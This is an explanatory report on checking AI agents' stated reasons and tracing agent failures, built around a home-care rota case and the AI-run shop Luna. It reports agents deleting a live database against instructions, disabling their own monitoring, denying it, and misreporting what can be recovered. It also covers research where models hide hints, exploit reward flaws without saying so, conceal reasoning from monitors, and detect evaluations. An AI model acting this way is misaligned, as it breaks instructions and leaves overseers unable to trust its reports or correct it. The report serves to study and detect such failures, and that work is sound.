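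It is also unclear what Luna told people about the closure. Pena quotes Axel Backlund, one of the founders, as saying that Luna wrote "a bunch of messages, to downplay the stats". It isn't clear from the quotation which "stats" he meant, or whether the apology that comes next, for "messing up the schedule", is his own or Luna's. Pena does not reproduce the messages, so the claim that Luna played down its error remains unconfirmed.

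The business had lost $13,000 by the time Luna answered the New York Times reporter's emailed questions. Asked about its biggest success, Luna replied that "the mix of technology and warmth is resonating". Because the question was about success, and the article mentions no question to Luna about the shop's closure, the reply may be less evasive than it sounds next to that loss.

In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna accepts responsibility in general terms. It lists decisions from one week, including changes to the staff schedule, and adds that "no human approved those decisions first". It also says that if the shop failed, the failure would be its own. This might reassure an owner, but it doesn't help them find out what happened to the staff schedule.

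Even Luna's simple statements were worth checking. NBC News Clone's *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, a copy of an NBC News report from the shop's opening, describes an email in which Luna listed "signing the lease" among its duties, though a person had signed it. In a phone call a few days earlier, Luna told the reporters that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor and explained why the tea suited the brand. Minutes later it wrote in an email: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." It then blamed a tendency to make up plausible details "under conversational pressure".

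That confession is probably no better as evidence than the first explanation, though it looks more candid. Luna's text side ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its voice ran on a smaller, faster Google model, so the email diagnosing the mistake very likely came from a different model than the one that made it. Luna's statement "I don't know why I said that" was accurate, but the diagnosis that followed was a guess.

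Some of Luna's reasons were too vague to check. RetailWire reports that when the founders asked what had inspired the shop's concept, Luna credited "data and reasoning". But Luna also wrote that it paid one employee $24 an hour and two others $22 because the first had more experience, which anyone with the three CVs could check. Even if the CVs confirmed this, they would show only that Luna could have set the pay for that reason, not that it did.

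### The attendance policy

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), an Inc. report based on a 14 August post by Andon Labs, describes the lateness rule in a staff handbook that Luna had written. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did not apply the rule until Andon Labs told it to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal.

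Andon Labs says the delay happened because the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Agents commonly keep notes in files and load only some of them into the model's input at a time. A rule in a file that isn't loaded has no effect on what the model does, even if the model wrote it. The handbook evidently still existed, since Luna found it when told to look. If an owner had asked Luna in July about its lateness policy, the question might well have prompted Luna to search for the handbook and give the correct rule. The owner might then have concluded that Luna was applying it.

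The published accounts disagree about what Luna did in the meantime. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training, while Inc. reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that a member of Andon's staff told Luna that earlier warnings had been issued, and that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, says Luna formally recorded six of 17 late arrivals. That figure is third-hand, but if it is right, it could explain why one reporter found warnings and another found leniency.

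The warnings matter because the handbook required one before dismissal. If Luna's recommendation relied on them, an investigator would need to know whether Luna had found them in its own records or accepted a person's word for them, but its stated reason would read the same either way.

Lateness was a good reason to dismiss this employee, and there were others. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the employee used the company card for snacks after Luna had withdrawn permission. Another time, the employee said they were going out to the store again, and Luna told them to stop because nobody else was there to watch the shop. All this had gone on for some time, but Luna recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs asked a leading question. The company acknowledged this, saying that Luna "needed a nudge" (Pirate Wires, 2026).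 People at the company also reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A dismissal letter that mentioned only lateness would be truthful but would omit the question that prompted the decision.

Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced would also have dismissed the employee, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This suggests the decision did not depend on a quirk of one model. The replays do not show what any of the models would have done without the nudge.

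Sources disagree about which model was behind the dismissal. Inc. names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in use when the shop opened. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen by 2 December. Anyone who asked Luna about the dismissal then would have been questioning a model that took no part in it, though it still went by Luna and had the same friendly manner.

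### When the agent is wrong about the facts

An agent can also misreport what it did or what can still be done. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

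The false statement about recovery could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a less stubborn user would have given up on recovery. A scheduling agent might similarly claim after a missed visit that no carer was free. The coordinator should check that claim against the rota before she apologises to the family for a staff shortage. In Mr Hale's case, it would have been untrue, because Ben could have reached him at 08:30.

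In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent with their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. An investigator can expose such a false denial only with records that the agent did not write and could not change.

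### What experiments on faithfulness have found

These cases show that an agent's account can be wrong, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need situations where they already know what caused an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic created such situations for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, and faithful reasoning text should have mentioned it. The researchers also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

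The researchers used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, and others were things a model ought to report, such as an answer from files it had no permission to see. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, and gave elaborate arguments for an answer the model had taken from the hint.

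The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a scoring flaw that let it earn points for wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. An operator who read only the reasoning would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

Those models are now several generations old, and their percentages are weak evidence about the models in use today. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) provides more recent evidence and identifies a cause that could recur in any model. During one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone monitoring the reasoning. But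 the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its text. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same risk arises further down the supply chain. A company that makes rota software may want its agent's reasons to sound professional, and may train it on examples that managers rated highly. If managers give low ratings to "I used the default because it was quicker", the agent could learn to stop writing that sentence but keep using the default.

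Testing is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that treats a situation as a test may act differently, or write different reasons, than it would at work. Good results from a supplier's tests are therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will act and explain itself in everyday scheduling than they appear to be. The 96% figure comes from tests of one model, and the rate in scheduling is probably lower because a routine rota change looks much less like an alignment test.

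### Why reasoning text is still worth keeping

Reasoning text still has some value despite these results. In the hint experiments, a model could use the hint without writing anything down, because copying an answer requires no intermediate steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a model needed written steps to reach its result, it had difficulty hiding what it was doing unless the researchers gave it considerable help.

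Reasoning text can also reveal things that actions alone do not. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs. When the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, much as Google's model did a year later.

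How far a coordinator can rely on reasoning text therefore depends on the task. If the agent had to weigh 14 changes against one another, it probably needed to write some of that out, so its text is likely to contain real steps. Re-entering one time limit is more like copying an answer from a hint. The model can do it without writing out any steps, so the reason beside the 06:13 entry is of the least dependable kind, even though that entry did the most harm.

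Text that admits a problem is usually more informative than text that doesn't. If the agent had written, "The care plan says 08:30, but the form only offers 11:00", the coordinator would have known where to look first. She would have learned very little from "All medical limits checked". She would still need to verify the admission, as Luna's email about the tea shows.

### How to test a stated reason

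An operator can treat each stated reason as a hypothesis about the cause and try to disprove it. The agent's stated reason for entering 11:00 is the rota guide. The operator or the software company first checks the trace to see whether the agent opened the guide before 06:13, whether version 3 was in force that day, and whether that version contained the rule. If the agent opened the guide only after someone had asked for an explanation, the hypothesis fails, unless the rule had reached the model another way, such as through its standing instructions.

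The trace may also point to a cause the agent did not mention. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending-machine agent that offered customers credit on terrible terms. A customer had asked it to include "trust and business scores" in every message, and it appeared to give those scores far more weight than profit. The customer's request was in the conversation, so a reader could suspect the scores without asking the agent.

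If the claim passes this check, the software company next changes the supposed cause and runs the same step again. It restores the exact input from 06:13 in a copy of the system that cannot alter the real rota, changes one thing, and records the new limit. Changing the rule to a different time is better than deleting it, because the new time will show up in the result if the agent is using the rule. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the company has to run each version several times, including the unchanged one.

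Suppose the rota software also has a form with a default limit for each part of the day, and the default for "morning" is 11:00. The company runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Change to the input | Runs with an 11:00 limit | Runs with a 10:00 limit | Runs with the correct 08:30 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Rota guide gives 10:00 for morning visits | 17 | 0 | 3 |
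| Form's default for "morning" is 10:00 | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The guide made no real difference, since 17 and 18 out of 20 are too close to tell apart. The limit depended on the form. The agent's explanation had cited a real rule with the right number in it, but that rule did not produce the entry. If the agency had believed the agent and rewritten the guide, the next insulin visit would have been just as likely to go wrong.

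A reason can also fail this test and still be partly right. If the agent would take 11:00 from either the guide or the form, changing only one of them might not change the result. When two sources contain the same value, the company should therefore also change both together. If the limit then changes, at least one of them matters, even though neither was needed on its own.

The number of runs matters most for rare errors. If the agent makes a mistake in one run out of ten, all 20 repeats will be correct about 12% of the time, and someone might conclude that the fault is gone. About 44 runs would reduce that risk to 1%. This many runs is practical when testing a single changed limit, because each run takes one short call to the model. Replaying a whole morning takes more calls, and it is more complicated because a different answer at one step changes what the agent sees at the next. Researchers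 have built benchmarks for locating the faulty step in such long runs.

The repeat has to use the same model version, instructions and tools as the original. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, a test on its replacement shows only what the replacement would do. Given what the UK AI Security Institute found, the input should look like ordinary work, not a test. It should contain the full original text where possible, although that means sending Mr Hale's health details to the model again. Replacing his name would protect him and probably not affect the limit, which the company can confirm by checking that the text with only his name changed still produces 11:00.

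Luna's dismissal decision could go through the same test. Luna's stated reason was repeated lateness under the handbook's rule. Andon Labs could restore the records from just before the nudge and run three versions: one with the handbook loaded and no comment from a person, one with only the request to find the handbook, and one with both that request and the question of whether the employee was the right fit. If Luna recommended a warning in the first two and dismissal in the third, the question about fit would be a more likely cause than the 17 late arrivals. The company's published replays varied the model, so they don't show which was the cause.

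## Can the step that caused a failure be found from the record?

To test the agent's stated reason, the software company had to know which step to repeat. In Mr Hale's case it was the entry at 06:13, but an agent that reschedules a whole team may take hundreds of steps in a morning, and most of them look harmless. Failure attribution means identifying which component, and which step, caused a run to fail. Since 2025 researchers have been testing whether language models can do this by reading the trace. The best models now pick the right step about half the time on short logs. They do worse on long ones, where even people often disagree about which step caused the failure.

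### Two definitions of the cause

Under the more common definition, the cause is the earliest error that led to the failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error which is not repaired before the run ends, and excludes steps that only carry out a faulty instruction. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the point of no return, the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable.

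In Mr Hale's case, the earliest error was the 11:00 limit that the agent wrote at 06:13. The optimiser and Ben only acted on it. Anyone who noticed the limit could still have prevented the late visit by correcting the rota before Ben set off for Mr Lund, shortly before 08:30. If no other qualified carer was near enough, the late visit became unavoidable once Ben left.

Ben was following his rota, so it would be odd to name him as the cause. Chen and colleagues avoid some results like this by attributing a failure to the step where a later participant, whose job is to catch errors, misses one. Their example is a checking agent that overlooks a fact invented two steps earlier. Under this rule, the coordinator's approval at 06:20 would be the step that caused the failure if her job included checking medical limits. But her screen did not show those limits, so she could hardly have checked them.

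The choice of definition can therefore shift the blame from the software to a member of staff, although the facts stay the same. An agency that wants to prevent a repeat needs to find the earliest error, because correcting it would have sent Ben to Mr Hale by 08:30. The later moments help the agency decide where to add a check.

### How a language model searches a log

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. It contains failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require web searches or calculations. The collection is less varied than that number suggests. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the logs come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task, and the other 58 come from one hand-built system, Magentic-One.

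Several people read the logs separately and marked the agent and the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. They then settled their differences by discussion. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and at first disagreed on about a fifth. The researchers compared three ways for a language model to find the marked step:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. It has all the evidence, but the important line may be buried in a very long text.
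- The model reads one more step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the decisive error. It may stop at a harmless slip, and it has to judge each step before seeing the consequences.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. This binary search needs only about eight decisions for 200 steps, but a wrong decision early on rules out the right step for good.

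The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while going through it step by step worked best for finding the step.

### How far has accuracy risen?

Newer models do much better on the same logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them to find the step that caused the failure, without any special method. The best scores were 52.4% on CaptainAgent's logs, which average nine steps, and 39.3% on Magentic-One's, which average 29. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer logs. These percentages imply test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so one Magentic-One log changes the score on that set by more than three points. Stronger models have come out since.

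Zheng and colleagues found signs that models contain more information about the failing step than appears in their answers. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, picked the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples and the model was given none.

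Early models were poor at finding the step that caused a failure partly because of how researchers prompted them. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the Magentic-One logs and reminded GPT-4o of the instructions that the human labellers had followed, which raised its accuracy from 6% to 24%.

Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 of the labels and considered 14 of them uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, two agents were at fault, and in seven, the reviewers could see no clear error at the marked step, with some runs counted more than once. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so the low scores partly reflect doubtful labels.

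Longer logs are a better guide to how these methods would do on a scheduling agent's work. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the error. Using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on both sets of logs, five existing methods found the step that caused the failure in 30% to 36% of Who&When's logs but in only 3% to 13% of the longer ones.

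One of the runs, from a travel-planning task, resembles Mr Hale's case. An agent recorded nightly lodging prices as if they covered both nights. Later steps checked the budget repeatedly and corrected a separate mistake in the cost of food and activities, but not the lodging total. A reader who starts from the final budget has to trace the lodging figure back through several checks that all appear to confirm it.

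The researchers' own method follows such a chain backwards. It summarises each part of the log, picks out suspicious steps and retrieves their original text. It then checks whether the instruction behind each step already contained the error. In Mr Hale's case, this would lead from Ben's late visit to the optimiser's rota and then to the limit the agent had supplied. The method found the right step in 24.1% of runs and the right role in 51.1%, though always naming the most common role in each source of runs would have found the right role in 40.3%.

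Two people who labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the comparisons, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Because people disagree this often, a model can't be expected to match a single label perfectly.

Many failures may not have a single cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yeonjun In, Sungchul Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Some of this disagreement may be about how serious a mistake has to be to count.

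The researchers argue that tests with a single right answer make models look worse than they are. They scored models on how well the models ranked the steps that the experts had marked. On the longer logs, the best model scored 0.44 out of 1, against 0.13 for random guesses. Rankings of that quality are clearly useful, but the result does not support the claim that the weakness lay in the tests and not in the models. Combining answers from three different models raised the score to 0.50, so an investigator would do better to collect a shortlist from several models than to trust one answer.

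Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, then inserts one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a run was kept only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 runs in which the step that caused the failure is known. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps and each contains one artificial mistake, so their failures are easier to trace than those in a real rota.

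A model can be trained to find the step that caused a failure. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on replayed runs and runs with deliberately added errors. It beat much larger general models by up to 18% on the Who&When benchmark.

### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from the log. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs and a description of each system, then removed parts of the record to see what difference each part made. All these figures are for GPT-4o, so the differences between rows matter more than the scores.

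| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus replay | 67% | 33% |

In Mr Hale's case, an output-only log would contain the 11:00 limit but not the line of the care plan that the agent had read, so a model analysing the log would have no evidence that the entry might be wrong.

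The scores in the table also depend on having the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure from the full trace fell from 30% to 26%. An investigator at a home-care agency will often have something equivalent, such as the 08:30 limit in the care plan.

Early errors were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The model located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. The error involving Mr Hale's limit occurred near the start, and its effect appeared four hours later.

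### Testing a suspected step by replay

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a finished transcript cannot show whether a step caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. It calls for researchers to back claims about cause with a rerun. The test of the agent's stated reason was a small rerun of this kind, but it stopped at the new limit. To learn how a step affected the whole morning, the software company would have to restore the entire system, not just the model's input, and let the agent and the optimiser continue from the changed step. It would compare how often the visit is late with and without the change, then repeat this for the other suspected steps.

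Ma and colleagues built a program that splits the log of a failed run into separate attempts, suggests a cause of failure for each, edits the instruction or plan at that point and lets the agents continue. This turned 18% of the failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suggested causes. A rerun refutes a suggested cause only if the agents follow the edited instruction and still fail.

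A successful repair doesn't prove that the edited step caused the failure, because different repairs can fix the same run. Sending a second carer to Mr Hale would also have prevented the late visit, but nobody would call the lack of a second carer the agent's error.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes the agent decide again from the same information instead of supplying a correction. Suppose a customer-service agent receives a trick message, looks up an order, decides to refund it and makes the payment. Redoing the look-up also means redoing the refund decision that follows, so the harmless look-up seems to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a clear difference. In this example, that step is the decision to refund, because the payment follows automatically. This rule is close to the point-of-no-return definition.

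Redoing the decision would not have been a good way to find the mistake in Mr Hale's limit. In the invented test results, the agent wrote 11:00 in 18 of 20 repeats when nothing had changed, so a fresh decision would rarely have saved the visit and the 06:13 step would hardly have stood out. To expose a mistake that the agent makes nearly every time, an investigator has to insert the correct limit or change the form's default. Shah's software allows both.

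Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Mr Hale's visit was late because the agent entered the wrong limit and the approval step did not catch it. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure, so testing one step at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each step adds to the failure over every possible order of adding the steps.

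In Shah's artificial test, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redone. If the program redoes both steps, the run fails in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. Keeping one original mistake raises this to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. Keeping a mistake adds 21 percentage points if the other step is redone and 70 if the other mistake is also kept, for an average of 45.5. Shah's program estimated 44 points for one step and 45 for the other.

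Shah checked the method only on artificial cases like this one. At Mr Hale's agency, one of the two steps was a human approval. Nobody can rerun it fairly, because the coordinator now knows what to look for.

### Why a replay may not match the original

Shah explains that a model's answers can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, because rounding varies slightly with how many requests the supplier's computer is processing together. A model running alone on a local computer can reproduce its answers exactly if it starts from the same random seed.

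Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring a saved state can fail to reproduce the original run, even in a test with no language model. They saved 24 states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one several times and continued with fixed instructions. The copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for nine of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and for 20 when 20% failed.

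The saved states had left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same in every version, so anyone who compared only outcomes would have missed the difference. Before testing a suspected cause, the software company should therefore rerun Mr Hale's morning unchanged and check that it reproduces the original entries.

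The company also has to restore the agent's notes and the rota together. If the notes contained 08:30 while the rota still had 11:00, the agent would face a contradiction that did not exist that morning.

A rerun can't reproduce people's responses. If the altered run sends Carla a message she never received on the day, no record shows how she would have answered. When a step can't be rerun, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model predict the result, so that part of the test is again a guess. Chen and colleagues observe only the three steps after a change, because unrelated differences build up later. Three steps might be enough to confirm that the optimiser would have received 08:30, but not that a carer would have arrived with the insulin.

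### Explaining a whole run

Many established methods for explaining AI are little help in finding a faulty step, because researchers designed them to explain single predictions. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared single predictions with multi-step tasks. For single predictions, they trained a simple classifier to identify advertisements for IT jobs, then used standard methods to score how much each word influenced its answer. The ranking of words stayed fairly stable when they altered the data slightly, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean no change.

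A word score makes sense here because one advertisement goes in and one answer comes out. In an agent's run, each action changes what the agent receives next. A list of the words that influenced the 06:13 entry would not show how the wrong limit got through the optimiser and the approval.

Chaduvula and colleagues studied whole runs, using 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. A GPT-5 judge read each trace, without being told the result, and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the current state. In the airline tasks, state-tracking errors appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent's handling of Mr Hale's limit would probably count as such an error, because it used 11:00 while the care plan still required 08:30.

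The exact ratio deserves little weight because the percentages correspond to 19 failures and 31 successes, while the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The marks also don't establish what caused a failure. The judge found incorrect tool use more often in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because the successful agents attempted more with their tools.

The researchers then reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no answers, trained a classifier to predict success from them and scored the influence of each answer. Keeping to the user's intention had the most influence, followed by tracking the state and using tools correctly. This summarises the whole set reasonably well, but a coordinator could not use it to find where one run went wrong. For that, Chaduvula and colleagues recommend keeping each explanation together with its evidence and the result of a check. In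 Mr Hale's case, this would mean keeping the claim that the changed limit delayed the visit together with the 06:13 entry, the care plan and the results of the reruns with 08:30.

The researchers labelled their runs with Docent, a tool for analysing agents' behaviour. An agency could use the same approach to search a large archive. Someone describes a problem in plain words, and a language model checks every trace for it. This is most useful for problems that no database field records, such as an agent misreading a carer's message. An ordinary database query that compares the optimiser's limits with those in the care plans would be a better way to find other clients with loosened limits.

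Totals from such searches can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful ones came through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify used that route, so the total did not show that it was more dangerous. Similarly, if most late visits are in the morning, the agency has to check what share of all its visits are in the morning.

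### What the benchmarks leave out for care

None of these benchmarks covers home-care rotas. The closest tasks are travel planning, which accounts for 685 of the 1,140 runs that Zhang and colleagues collected. A travel planner also has to fit activities into limited time and money, but it doesn't have to replace a sick carer at short notice. The labels usually name an agent or a software component, so they are poorly suited to describing an approval by a coordinator who could not see the limits.

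Most benchmarks also allow only one cause per failure. The three used in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* each label one decisive step and one responsible agent per run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels several contributing steps but excludes runs that failed only because of infrastructure errors, on the grounds that the cause is trivial to identify. The fault in Columbus, where missed appointments never reached the rescheduling queue, was a kind of infrastructure error, and staff took weeks to notice it.

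Sometimes the task itself is wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that separates agents' failures from defects in software-engineering tasks. When its AI judge could run code and tests, its agreement with people scored 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. In home care, the equivalent defect would be a wrong time in a care plan. A nurse would have to check the plan, because an AI judge cannot test it by running it.

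Failure attribution also starts only after someone knows that a run has failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without raising an error, and that the effects of a bad decision may appear only many steps later. Sometimes people outside the organisation notice first. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five reports from September and October 2026 about AI agents' activity on the public internet. In two of them, the investigators could not identify the model or its operator, so they had nobody to ask for the trace.

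## Do explanations help care staff notice and correct bad schedules?

The care coordinator who approved the new rota at 06:20 was the first person who could have noticed that Mr Hale's time limit was wrong. Her screen showed no explanation, and one might well have helped her. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, because most studies of explained schedules don't measure whether people catch mistakes.

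An explanation can have four separate effects: staff may like it, trust the system more, spot an error, or find the cause after a failure. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the act of accepting or rejecting an output. A coordinator could distrust the agent and still approve all 14 changes because the first visits are about to start.

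Some studies of scheduling measure only people's opinions. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared explanations of a meeting schedule and preferred the shorter ones. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) tested schedules for household appliances on 128 people. Those who could ask "why this rather than that?" were more satisfied with the schedule and rated it more helpful. These results don't show whether anyone at a care agency would notice a bad schedule.

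### Students repairing hospital rosters

*Describe or Direct?* (O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a coordinator's work, from Auckland. The participants were 20 final-year medical imaging students who knew hospital work from about 43 weeks of placements but had no formal experience of rostering. Each student worked through up to 20 problems in Rosterlab's commercial rostering software. In every problem the rules clashed so that no valid roster existed, and the student had to find a change that made one possible.

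A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote two types of explanation. Descriptive ones identified what was wrong and left the solution to the student, while prescriptive ones suggested what to do. The students received the two types on alternate problems and could ask for a new explanation at any time. After each problem they gave the system seven ratings, five of which made up a trust score.

The students trusted the system slightly more when its explanations were prescriptive, telling them what to do, than when they were descriptive, with median scores of 3.62 and 3.36. They also generated fewer explanations when these were prescriptive, a median of 1.43 against 2.00. On average, they made 3.1 failed attempts with prescriptive explanations and 4.1 with descriptive ones, and took about four and a half minutes instead of six. With only 20 students, the differences in failed attempts and time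 could easily be due to chance.

Nobody checked the explanations for accuracy, so it is hard to say whether the extra trust was a good thing. Students reported that when the model offered several solutions, one was usually wrong. One student lost some trust after the model made something up, but carried on as before because "you have to trust it in order for the thing to work". Another stopped following the suggestions and used them only to decide which part of the roster to look at, which seems sensible when the suggestions are unreliable. Some students hesitated to make changes that seemed unkind to the fictional employees.

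The students always knew something was wrong, because the software could not produce a roster. They also found out at once whether their repair had worked, so a bad explanation delayed them by only a few minutes. The coordinator had neither advantage, because nothing on her screen suggested a problem before Ben found Mr Hale unwell. The experiment tested how people correct a problem they already know about. Every student had explanations of one type or the other, so it also can't show that either type was better than none.

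### Nurses in a Taiwanese hospital

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, studied a system in real use among 156 nurses in eight departments of a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan. Managers made the rosters by hand from January to June 2023, and an optimiser made them from July to December. A separate model estimated how much work each nurse could take on, and nurses could look up which factors, such as recent overtime, most affected their own estimate.

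Time spent on scheduling fell from 32 to 6 hours a month, and the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. Nurses' satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, and their trust in the system's recommendations rose from 2.8 to 4.1.

These are large changes, but the hospital introduced the optimiser, the explanations, an hour of training and a new oversight committee at the same time. No department carried on as before, so we can't tell from the figures which of these made the difference, or whether something else in the hospital changed that summer. Shia and colleagues acknowledge this but still attribute the fall in errors mainly to the checking that explanations made possible. The optimiser would probably have achieved much of the fall without explanations, since in their own comparison an optimiser alone met every hard constraint. The hospital could have separated the two effects by giving the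 optimiser to all eight departments and the explanations to only four.

Of the 156 nurses, 82 looked at the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. These nurses tended to be more satisfied, though satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. In a survey, 122 nurses agreed that the explanations helped them understand their shifts, but Shia and colleagues did not test whether anyone had understood correctly. The explanations covered only the workload estimate, while the optimiser chose shifts based on everyone's needs together. A nurse could learn that overtime had affected her estimate and still not know why she, rather than a colleague, was working on Saturday night.

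Managers found the explanations useful in disputes. One reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules, because the manager could show the explanation to anyone who questioned a shift. The schedules may have become fairer, or nurses may have found a chart hard to argue with. The second possibility would be a loss, since complaints are one way a manager finds out about a bad schedule.

Some of the published numbers are puzzling too. One table lists 164 night shifts before the change across eight departments, including intensive care. Over six months, that would be fewer than one a night. I would not put much weight on the exact size of any improvement here.

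### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

Experiments outside scheduling can directly measure whether people spot errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants probably could not solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different beside the answers.

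| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% | 64% |
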